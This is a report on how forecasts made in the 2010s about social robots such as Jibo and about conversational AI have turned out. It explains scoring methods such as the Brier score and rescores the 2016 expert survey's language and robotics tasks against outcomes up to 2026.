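# How 2010s forecasts about social robots and conversational AI turned out

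## What was forecast, and how an old forecast is scored

A social robot is a physical robot built mainly to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression, rather than to do chores. Conversational AI is software that exchanges speech or text with a person. In the 2010s, people made many predictions about each, with dates attached. Researchers answered surveys, market analysts sold forecasts of unit sales, companies announced shipping dates, and journalists repeated much of this. Most of those dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

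In November 2017, TIME magazine named Jibo, a talking table-top robot with a swivelling body and an animated face, one of the year's best inventions. It also put Jibo on the issue's cover, according to the University of Michigan's *Say hello to Jibo, the countertop robot* (2018). TIME's *The 25 Best Inventions of 2017* said Jibo could giggle, dance and turn towards whoever called it, and that it "could fundamentally reshape how we interact with machines." TIME also thought Jibo might be hard to sell at $899 because it could not yet play a requested song or work with other companies' apps. Jibo's maker was winding down about a year later.

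As of 2026, robots like Jibo are a niche product. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports sales of nearly 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024, of which 97% did domestic tasks. The remaining 3%, roughly 600,000 robots, includes those for companionship, education, care and all other uses. The niche is growing, at least in China, where TMTPost's *消费级小型机器人卖爆了，6月以来AI陪伴机器人销量同比增长超五成* (December 2026) reports that sales of AI companion robots since June were more than 50% higher than a year earlier. Nursing homes in several Chinese cities have also begun buying such robots, though a market analyst told Li, Chen and Yu (*How large is China's companion robot market?*, 2026) that public awareness and large-scale use were still developing. By comparison, ChatGPT, which has no body, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT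 AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026).

How far did the forecasters of the 2010s see this coming? Answering that takes some agreed vocabulary and a way of keeping score.

### The machines and the software

The 2021 review *What Makes a Robot Social?* found no universally agreed definition of a social robot. Most definitions depend on the robot's purpose and on its having a body. The 2026 review *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, for instance, counts robots whose primary purpose is to support social interaction or take part in it. It also requires a physical body that can act on its surroundings, which rules out virtual avatars, and it excludes cleaning robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction in its industry statistics, with a class for robots whose main purpose is to interact with and entertain users at home.

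A cleaning robot does one household chore, such as vacuuming. The federation groups cleaning robots and social robots together as "consumer robots", meaning robots that anyone can set up and use without professional training. An analyst who predicted a boom in consumer robots could therefore turn out right because of robot vacuums alone, even if the text of the forecast was all about companion robots.

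A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a human, usually with two arms and often with two legs. It may be a social robot or a machine that carries boxes in a warehouse.

A voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, is a program that answers spoken requests. In the 2010s, voice assistants mostly handled these one at a time. A chatbot converses in text. The chatbots of the 2010s mostly ran on scripts and menus of "intents", the purposes a designer expects a customer to have, such as changing a booking. They could not handle requests that were not on the menu. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and nobody has to write out its conversations in advance. A language agent is a language model that converses and carries out tasks with software tools.

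Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011. In 2014 Amazon introduced the Echo speaker with its assistant Alexa, SoftBank unveiled the humanoid robot Pepper, and Jibo's founders crowdfunded their robot. Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots in 2016, which set off a short boom. Jibo reached its buyers in 2017. The same year, with far less publicity, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. Sony brought back its robot dog aibo in January 2018, while several home-robot startups were heading for closure. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Language software then spread very fast, and by 2026 language agents were doing long pieces of professional work.

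### Capability and adoption

A capability forecast is a prediction that something will be technically possible by a certain date. An adoption forecast is a prediction that a given number or share of people will buy or use something by a certain date. People in the 2010s often combined the two in one sentence, understandably, since a robot that cannot hold a conversation will not sell as a conversation partner. But either forecast can turn out right when the other turns out wrong.

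Suppose someone predicted in 2012 that within ten years a company would build a table-top robot that could recognise faces, turn to a speaker and chat a little. Jibo fulfilled that prediction years early. If the same person had also predicted that a tenth of households would own one, the outcome would have depended on the price, what else buyers already had in the kitchen, and whether they still enjoyed the robot in its third month. A laboratory demonstration can't settle any of these. A device can also become common despite limited abilities. A forecast that millions of homes would contain a talking device came true through smart speakers that could barely handle a follow-up question.

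The roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2018 list of dated predictions, one of the better-known sets, has some entries with separate dates for a demonstration and for products. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) lists a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The first and last of these dates are nine years apart, and neither predicts how many households will buy the robot.

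The two kinds of forecast also need different evidence. One public demonstration is enough to confirm a capability forecast. Refuting one is harder, because a lab may be able to do something and never show it. The problem is worse when the forecast is about what is "feasible". In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. When scoring that survey, Levermore (2023) pointed out that anything that has been done must have been feasible, but a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. Checking an adoption forecast requires counting, and the result depends on what is counted.

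A forecast can be right about how many people will use a product but wrong about when, so a scoring method should score the two separately. For example, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company announced more than a billion active users in July 2026.

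### Four ways to keep score

Scoring a forecast begins with resolution, which means deciding by a stated rule whether the forecast came true. Brooks's *predictions scorecard* gives such a rule for his own list. A "by 2018" entry is accurate if the event happened in 2018, and a "no earlier than 2019" entry is accurate if it did not happen in 2018 or before. The rule is clear enough for a stranger to apply. The next step depends on whether the forecaster gave a probability, a quantity or a date.

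**Probabilities: the Brier score.** This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ its outcome. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave 80% to "software will transcribe telephone calls as well as a typist by 2020" and 60% to "a home robot will sell a million units by 2020". If the first happened and the second did not, the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and the score is their average, 0.20.

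A score of 0.20 is better than answering 50% to every question, which always scores exactly 0.25 because the gap between forecast and outcome is one half, and the score squares that gap. A forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time. Levermore adds that picking probabilities at random between 0 and 100% gives a score of about 0.33.

A forecaster can beat 0.25 with little skill, however, when most events on a list don't happen. If only one in ten happens, someone who knows only that most such predictions fail, and says 10% every time, scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. In general, always forecasting the true frequency b scores b(1 − b). On a list of bold claims about home robots, where nearly everything failed, a score of 0.15 would be poor.

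Most public forecasts of the 2010s were statements that something *will* happen, with no probability attached. If "will" is read as 100%, a miss gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, but few speakers meant the word so literally. Marking such forecasts right or wrong is more honest than inventing a probability to compute a Brier score.

**Calibration.** A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each probability with the share of events in that group that happened. For example, a forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance and ten others a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated if seven of the first ten and two of the second ten happen. But calibration alone does not show that a forecaster knows anything about particular cases.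 Someone who gave all twenty events a 45% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, since nine of the twenty happened. The first forecaster gets a better Brier score, 0.185 compared with 0.2475, for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

Checking calibration also takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent predictions at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time, by chance. The curve that Levermore drew for the 2016 survey had seven forecasts at 50% and only one at 90%, so we can learn almost nothing from its upper end.

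**Quantities: the log ratio.** For unit sales, users or revenue the useful measure is the natural logarithm of the actual quantity divided by the forecast quantity:

log ratio = ln (actual ÷ forecast)

A forecast's score is the natural log of the actual figure divided by the forecast. A score of zero means the forecast was exact, and a negative score means it was too high. If an analyst predicted that a million social robots would be sold in 2020 and the actual figure was 100,000, the score is ln(0.1), or about −2.3. The log treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. A forecast of double the actual figure scores −0.69, and a forecast of half the actual figure scores +0.69. Percentages measured against the forecast would treat the two unequally, because sales can fall short of a forecast by at most 100% but can exceed it by any amount. The score is undefined when the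 actual figure is zero, as with robots that never shipped, so those cases need to be counted separately.

The **slippage factor** for a forecast date is the time delivery took divided by the time promised. A company that promises delivery in twelve months and delivers in thirty has a slippage factor of 2.5. On-time delivery gives a factor of 1. If the product still hasn't been delivered, only a lower bound can be calculated. For example, a robot promised in January 2016 for January 2018, and still undelivered in January 2026, has a factor of at least 5. The factor penalizes a delay more heavily when the promised time is short. A six-month delay gives a factor of 3 for a three-month promise but only 1.1 for a five-year promise.

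### What spoils a retrospective

Making sure the numbers are meaningful is harder than doing this arithmetic, and a retrospective can get that wrong in several ways.

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to scoring an old forecast. TIME's remark that Jibo's technology could reshape how people interact with machines has no date or threshold, and the word "could" makes it compatible with nearly any outcome. The University of Michigan article said that Jibo might "one day" assist people with special needs, which no later event can refute. Even precise questions can be hard to score, because equivalent wordings draw different answers. Levermore gives an example from the 2016 survey. When the question was in which year AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When the question was how likely this was within ten years, the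 median was 27.5%. The first answer implies a 50% chance within ten years, so the two cannot both be what the researchers believed. A retrospective that scores only one of them is partly measuring the effect of the question's wording.

Definitions also change between a forecast and its scoring, as the definition of "robot" has for decades. Ackerman's *Social Home Robots* (2018) observed that much of what the more sophisticated home robots of the 1980s did, such as switching lights or watching the house, is now called home automation. TIME's Jibo entry called the Amazon Echo and Google Home "personal robots", though neither can move. The 2025 review protocol *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI* notes that one author leaves room for counting chatbots as social robots, while most definitions require a body. Under the looser definitions, failed forecasts of a companion robot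 in the home would count as correct.

Statistics also change between editions. The robot federation's 2025 edition put consumer robot sales in 2024 at close to 20.1 million. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the federation's release on its 2026 edition, gives almost 34.2 million for 2025, an increase of 37%, which implies about 25 million for 2024. The two figures for 2024 differ because the federation surveys a sample of suppliers that changes every year and does not scale it up to the whole industry. It strongly discourages comparison between editions. An analyst who had forecast 20.1 million for 2024 would have a log ratio of zero by the 2025 edition and about +0.22 by the 2026 edition. Errors of that size in a sales forecast are therefore not worth arguing over, though errors of −2 are.

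In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard, for cases where the thing seems to have arrived but is not what people had promised. One example is the robotaxi. Companies promised cars that would drive themselves. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks lists three groups of people who support them: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come out to shut a door. His other example is the flying car. In 2018 the phrase meant a vehicle that could both drive on the road and fly. It has since come to mean an electric helicopter with several rotors and no wheels, which is not yet in commercial service.

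The category is useful but risky when forecasters score themselves. Brooks says openly that he wants to claim accuracy in such cases, and a forecaster who can decide afterwards that the real thing has not really arrived is hard to prove wrong. However, Brooks has also changed a criterion to his own disadvantage. His prediction that driverless taxis would not serve fifty large American cities before 2028 originally meant taxis with no human help, but he now counts remotely assisted services. It is safest to score the original wording first and record separately what arrived instead. Home companions will often need this treatment, because many people now talk to a machine in the evening about their day, as the robot makers foresaw, but they mostly use a phone rather than a robot.

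The choice of cases also affects how forecasts score. People retell the story of Jibo because it is a good story, and anyone who collects forecasts by recalling memorable flops will conclude that forecasters are bad at forecasting. TIME's list included Jibo, but it also included the Tesla Model 3, which the company was then struggling to build at all and which went on to sell in the millions. Judging the magazine's eye for inventions by Jibo alone would give a different answer from judging it by all twenty-five entries. The same care applies to choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go, because if it contains only notorious failures, the estimate will always be failure.

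Hindsight can also distort the scoring. In 2026 it seems obvious that an $899 robot without music would not last, and that software trained on enough text would learn to converse. The only real protection is to go by what people wrote at the time. In July 2018, when Jibo was still on sale, Ackerman wrote that social home robots had yet to find a useful niche after 35 years of trying, and was sceptical of presenting them as members of the family. So a careful observer could have known better about the robots. It is much less clear that people who underrated language software could have known better, because the chatbots of the time were bad.

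Hindsight can also affect a score when forecasters judge their own predictions. In mid-2026 Brooks marked seven of his as settled, although their dates ran from 2026 to 2028, because he judged that nothing could now change the result. The reasons he gives look sound, but choosing when to score a prediction gives a forecaster an advantage that an outside scorer should not allow.

Finally, outcomes are often not independent of each other, and this may be the most underrated problem of all. Suppose a survey from the 2010s asked about essays, computer code, factual questions and telephone calls. These look like four tests of the forecasters. But one development, the large language model, bears on all of them, so a person who missed it will be wrong several times over for a single mistake. For n forecasts whose errors have an average correlation ρ with each other, a standard formula gives the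 number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry about as much information as 1.9 independent forecasts. The 0.5 is invented, and nobody has measured the true correlation, but for any plausible value, a long table of hits and misses about AI may contain only a handful of separate lessons. Market forecasts have the same weakness when analysts read one another's reports before writing their own.

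### Which forecasts count

Because of these problems, we should choose forecasts by a rule before looking at how they turned out. This report counts a forecast if it was published on a known date from 2010 to 2019, has a stated time frame, and can be checked by 2026. We require publication so that nobody can improve a forecast now. In his original post of January 2018, Brooks wrote that his predictions would stay on view so that people could hold him to them.

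The 2019 cut-off excludes forecasts by anyone who had seen GPT-3. Forecasts must also be checkable by 2026, which rules out those for 2040, but if a survey also gave odds for nearer years, those odds can still be used. TIME's sentence about Jibo fails the rule, even though the robot became famous.

Counting only public, dated forecasts skews the collection towards optimism about robots. People who expected home robots to fail mostly had no reason to publish a numerical forecast, while companies raising money and analysts selling market reports had strong reason to publish a high one. A poor average score for the collection therefore doesn't measure what everyone in the 2010s believed.

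## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, emailed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of them, 352 researchers, answered. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the questions and the median answers. When Levermore scored the forecasts in 2023, he knew of no other comprehensive survey of AI experts that covered both the near and distant future.

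The main question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and nobody can score those forecasts yet. The survey also covered 32 "narrow tasks", and the median forecast for many of them was within ten years. Ten of the tasks involve everyday work with language, and three require a physical robot.

Grace and Salvatier asked some researchers how many years it would take for each narrow task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each researcher saw four of the 32 tasks, picked at random. If all 352 researchers answered, each task got 44 replies (352 × 4 ÷ 32), or about 22 for each form of the question. So the "expert forecast" for laundry folding is the median guess of about two dozen people, many of whom had probably never worked on a robot.

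These are the five tasks closest to what makers of home robots and chatbots were promising at the time, with the median answers to both questions.

| Task | Wording | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human" employee of a clothing shop | 2, 5.5, 10 | 55% |
| LEGO | "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", and do it "using non-specialized robotics hardware" | 5, 10, 15 | 57.5% |
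| 5 km race | "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", by means of "a bipedal robot body" | 5, 10, 20 | 30% |
| Essay | "Write an essay for a high-school history class", of a kind to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2, 7, 15 | 25% |
| Telephone banking | "Provide phone banking services as well as human operators can", but "without annoying customers more than humans" | 3, 6, 10 | 40% |

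Scoring the forecasts depends on the exact conditions of each task. A robot fails the laundry task if it folds well but slowly, and fails the LEGO task if it was built specially for bricks. Later summaries tend to drop or change such conditions. Levermore's table has "Fold laundry as well as humans", with no mention of speed, and Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, has "as well as the best humans", a much higher standard than the median shop assistant.

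### Levermore's scoring

Levermore used the survey's question about dates to check the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The survey defined "feasible" as doable within a year, so he compared what labs had publicly done by then with the probabilities researchers had given for five and a half years. He judged that labs had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He roughly estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

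To get a probability for five and a half years, he rounded down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated, and raised anything below 10% to 10%. For transcribing speech, the median forecasts were 10% at five years and 50% at ten, so he used 10%.

Levermore published two versions of the result. The one on AI Impacts' blog, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023), gives a Brier score of 0.19. The version on the main site gives 0.21 and includes the full table of forecasts and outcomes. We use 0.21 because anyone can recompute it from that table. With Levermore's rounding, the 32 squared differences between forecast and outcome add up to 6.80, and 6.80 ÷ 32 = 0.2125.

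Levermore called this fairly good, partly because earlier or later dates would have scored worse. He reports that the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ) if the researchers had put every task 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every task 1.5 times nearer. Applying his stated rounding rule to his table gives lower figures, about 0.24 and 0.25, but either shift still worsens the score. This is some evidence that the overall pace the researchers forecast was about right.

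The researchers' score is weaker evidence that they could tell which tasks were more likely to happen. Someone who knew in hindsight that ten of the 32 would happen, but nothing else, and gave every task the same 31%, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly what the researchers scored. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random gives an average score of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. Levermore got 0.31 from a single shuffle, which overstates how much better than chance the researchers did. The tasks that happened had an average rounded forecast of 30%, compared with 17% for those that didn't, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks were more likely, but not a great deal.

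Levermore says that the outcomes are also partly matters of judgement. He marked the task of beating professional testers at all Atari games as unmet, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system. The surveyed researchers' forecast for that task was 10% after rounding, so changing this verdict would raise the overall score from 0.21 to 0.24.

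### Language tasks and physical tasks

The average of 0.21 covers two groups of tasks that had very different results. Levermore noticed that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Below are the ten language tasks and the three physical ones from his table, with his rounded probabilities and his verdicts of February 2023.

| Task | Probability at 5.5 years | Happened by February 2023? | Squared gap |
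|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Telephone banking | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Transcribe speech as well as humans | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Write simple Python code | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended questions better than experts | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
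| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Write a history essay | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Explain a game-playing program's moves | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| **Average of the ten language tasks** | | | **4.34 ÷ 10 = 0.43** |
| Fold laundry | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Win a 5 km race | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| **Average of the three physical tasks** | | | **0.27 ÷ 3 = 0.09** |

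A score of 0.43 is worse than picking numbers at random would give. Rounding explains at most a little of this. If we draw a straight line between the stated points, so that transcription gets 14% and the essay 38%, the language score falls only to 0.41 and the physical score rises to 0.10. By these estimates, the researchers expected 2.7 of the ten language tasks to happen, but six of them happened.

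The choice of ten tasks affects the figure more. The survey included three other text tasks: deciphering an unknown language from a single parallel document, learning a language from subtitled films, and writing a bestseller. None had been achieved, and the researchers had given each a low probability, so adding them lowers the language score to 0.34. That is still bad, but it suggests that the researchers mainly underestimated ordinary question-answering and coding, and were rightly cautious about more unusual tasks.

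The score of 0.09 is also little evidence of insight about robots. It reflects low odds on two tasks that robots had not yet done, which any sceptic could have given. A person who put 10% on all three physical tasks would have scored 0.01. The researchers did worse because they gave laundry folding about a 50% chance by then.

The language score also depended heavily on when the survey was scored. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, three months before Levermore wrote. Alexander reports that the judges credited ChatGPT with meeting five more of the survey's milestones. Going by the forecast dates he lists, four of these were language tasks in the table above: the three kinds of question-answering, and explaining a program's moves. If Levermore had scored the survey in mid-November 2022, with those four unmet, three of their squared gaps would have been 0.01 instead of 0.81,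 the one for factual questions would have stayed at 0.25, and the language score would have been 0.19 instead of 0.43.

An earlier count gave the opposite impression. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected about 3.9 milestones to be achieved by January 2022, and found that two had been. The gap was well within chance, but it made the respondents seem a little too optimistic at the time. A year later they seemed much too pessimistic about language. This is a clear example of the problem of correlated outcomes from the previous section, because one product decided several forecasts at once.

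### Running, folding and building in 2026

Ten years have passed since the survey, so its forecasts about physical tasks are now due. The chances question covered a ten-year period. Ten years was also the median forecast for both the race and the LEGO set, and the researchers were 90% confident of laundry folding within that time.

The race forecast is the easiest to settle. In 2025, 21 humanoids started the Beijing half-marathon and only six finished, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. All six took more than two and a half hours, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), and operators had to guide the robots throughout. After that race, it seemed very unlikely that a robot would beat the best human runners within a year.

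On 19 April 2026, a robot built by the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record holder, Jacob Kiplimo, took about 57 minutes in Lisbon the month before, according to AP's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026). The winning robot navigated by itself. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished faster, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

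The survey asked about a 5 km race, but the winning robot averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 km over 21 km. Joshua Cheptegei ran 5,000 metres on a track in about 12:35 in 2020. We count the task as achieved, although the robots ran separately from the humans, as CBS News' *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) makes clear, so strictly speaking no robot has beaten a champion in a race. With a margin this large, that objection seems pedantic. The median answer to the dates question was ten years, and the robot did it in just under ten.

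Robots still struggle with laundry, by contrast. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University says that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to ironing. The 2016 task was only folding, which is easier, but Fung says that this is still a challenge. Clothes differ in shape, size and material, and a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot picks up a corner. At the Beijing games where robots struggled with practical work, one ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Karen Liu, a computer scientist quoted in Glickman's *I robot battono i record ma non piegano i panni* (2026), said that most people would guess that a backflip is harder than folding the washing.

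The best recent result comes from a French startup, Gobano Robotics. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that its robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours, with a success rate of 99.5% and 68% of a human worker's throughput. However, the task required the robot to be "as fast" as a person, and a shop assistant folds jumpers and trousers as well as towels. Laundry workers are probably faster at folding towels than shop assistants, though, so 68% may understate how close the robot is. Several companies also sell or advertise home robots that fold. DeGeurin describes the ones from LG and Weave Robotics as early products costing thousands of dollars, and notes that a person wearing a headset remotely controls a third, Neo, as it does chores.

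We count laundry folding as not achieved because nobody has shown that it meets the survey's definition. The definition requires only that a well-funded lab could build a folding machine for shops within a year if it wanted to, and someone could argue that this is already true.

LEGO assembly is further off. In 2016 the survey's note on the state of the art mentioned a robot that could join single large bricks. *Prompt-to-Product* (2025) describes a two-armed system that built each of its test designs in one attempt. An earlier two-armed system had built a model tap in one of five attempts and a model fish in none. But the newer system used purpose-made tools with cameras on the ends of its arms, and the survey ruled out specialized hardware. *BrickCraft* (2026) uses an ordinary arm and gripper, guided by a manual, but builds with only two shapes of Duplo, the large bricks for toddlers. As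 recently as October 2026, *JARVIS* offered more than 200,000 simulated and real assembly tasks for training robots to follow visual instructions. All this is a long way from assembling "any LEGO set", which would include sets with thousands of small parts, axles and stickers.

### The same forecasts at ten years

With these outcomes we can score the 13 tasks again. We can round the answers to the dates question, as Levermore did, or use the ten-year probabilities that researchers stated directly in answer to the chances question.

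We still accept the six language tasks that Levermore accepted in 2023, and Alexander judged that AI managed the school essay later that year. We don't need to judge translation and reading aloud, because both sets of probabilities give them 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. We count the remaining task, telephone banking, as feasible because language agents now handle far longer and more varied work than ordering a replacement bank card, but how annoyed the customers are is hard to judge from outside.

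| Task | Probability from dates question | Probability from chances question | Achieved by late 2026? | Squared gap, dates | Squared gap, chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 50% | 50% | Makes no difference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Telephone banking | 90% | 40% | Probably | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Transcribe | 50% | 65% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Read aloud | 50% | 50% | Makes no difference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
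| Python | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factual questions | 90% | 50% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Open-ended questions | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 50% | 40% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Essay | 50% | 25% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Explain moves | 50% | 30% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| **Language average** | | | | **0.20** | **0.31** |
| Laundry | 90% | 55% | No | 0.81 | 0.30 |
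| 5 km race | 50% | 30% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| LEGO | 50% | 57.5% | No | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| **Physical average** | | | | **0.44** | **0.37** |

At five and a half years the physical forecasts looked far better than the language ones, but at ten years they look worse, whichever question we use. If telephone banking turns out not to be feasible after all, the language averages become 0.28 and 0.29, and the physical ones are still higher.

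The reversal is fragile, however. On the dates question, it depends entirely on laundry. If we gave laundry the benefit of the doubt, the physical average would drop from 0.44 to 0.17, slightly better than the language average. Eight of the ten language forecasts on that question are 50%, so they barely test the researchers' accuracy at this horizon. On the chances question, the biggest physical error is for the race, where the researchers were too pessimistic. They overestimated how well robots would handle objects and underestimated how well they would run, at least on a known road (a later section discusses why progress in handling objects has been so slow).

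One confident miss is also weak evidence, by itself, that the researchers were overconfident. On the question that asked for dates, they gave nine of the 32 tasks a 90% chance of happening within ten years, and a well-calibrated group should expect about one of the nine to fail. Four had happened by February 2023. Laundry would account for the one expected failure, but Alexander noted in June 2023 that AI had still not beaten the best humans at Angry Birds, which the researchers had been 90% sure would happen by 2022.

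### The objection that the distance never changes

Alexander began his essay by admiring the 2016 forecasts. He counted six milestones whose median forecast dates were too early and six whose dates were too late, and found the researchers' stated ranges wrong only once, on Angry Birds. The median date for the essay-writing milestone was exactly right. He changed his mind when he looked at the second survey.

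In the summer of 2022, Grace repeated the survey with the same wording and about 740 respondents, only about 6% of whom had taken part before. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new group expected, and none came late or on time. Some had already been met before the survey. For example, AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for that task was 2027. ChatGPT met five milestones about three months after the survey closed, when the median forecasts had been roughly four to ten years.

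His explanation is that the researchers were mostly giving a distance, not a date. If a task sounds hard but not hopeless, "about six years" is a sensible-sounding thing to say in any year. In 2016 that put the task in 2022 and looked prescient, and in 2022 it put the task in 2028 and looked foolish. To test this he measured how far each median date had moved between the surveys. A group that knew the true date would not move it at all, unless it learned something new. A group reciting a fixed distance would move it by six years in six years. The median movement was three. (The mean was only about one, because the dates for mathematical theorems, the Putnam mathematics contest and a bestselling novel had come forward by 14 to 29 years.)

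Here are the dates for some of the tasks above.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by late 2026 |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | April 2026 |
| LEGO | 2026 | 2027 | Not by late 2026 |
| Essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |

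The race fits the theory because both surveys put it ten years away. Alexander could not have known about this case in 2023, but it supports his argument. The first group predicted the date correctly, while the second, with six more years of evidence about walking robots, was wrong by about six years.

The laundry forecasts fit the theory almost as well, at five and a half years away in 2016 and five in 2022, but the theory is less convincing here. Robots had made little visible progress with laundry in those six years, so forecasters should have moved the date back. A sliding date is suspicious only where work was progressing, as it was in language. The 2022 group had little excuse for its language forecasts, because GPT-3 had been out for two years.

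Later surveys moved the 2016 forecasts in both directions. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked another group of researchers about 18 of the tasks, and 13 of the forecasts, including the one for LEGO assembly, came out earlier than in 2016, even though the new question used the harder test of public achievement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Of the 18 tasks it compared with 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier. In the year after ChatGPT, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks, but by only one year on average. Each 2016 figure is based on so few answers that some of this movement must be noise.

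The effect of wording is harder to dismiss. In the ten-year table, researchers asked for dates were in effect 90% sure of telephone banking within ten years, while those asked for chances gave it 40%. For laundry the figures were 90% and 55%. The researchers were split into halves at random, so the differences must come from the question or from the small samples, and asking for chances mostly produced later forecasts. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, people asked for dates put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, and people asked for chances put it 34 years away.

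The gaps are larger when the event itself is described in two ways. Alexander points out that the 2016 group expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2061, but not to be able to take over every *occupation* until 2138. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 77-year gap is hard to explain. In 2023 the two dates were 2047 and 2116. Alexander concludes that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot, and it is hard to interpret these numbers differently.

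### What survives of the claim that the experts were accurate

The researchers were about right on the scale of a decade, and less wrong than anyone who dismissed the survey as hype. When they were asked for dates, their median answer for each of the ten language tasks was between five and ten years away, and at least seven of the ten came true in that time. This view was uncommon in 2016, when chatbots struggled even with their own menus. Alexander doubts that most journalists, technology executives or history teachers would then have expected AI to write good school essays by 2023, and he is surely right.

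The commonly cited figure, ten achievements against nine expected, deserves less credit. The totals were close because faster progress than forecast in language offset slower progress in games and robotics, and because Levermore happened to count just after ChatGPT's release. The individual dates also deserve little trust, since rephrasing the question could halve a probability, and a new group surveyed with the same method six years later missed badly.

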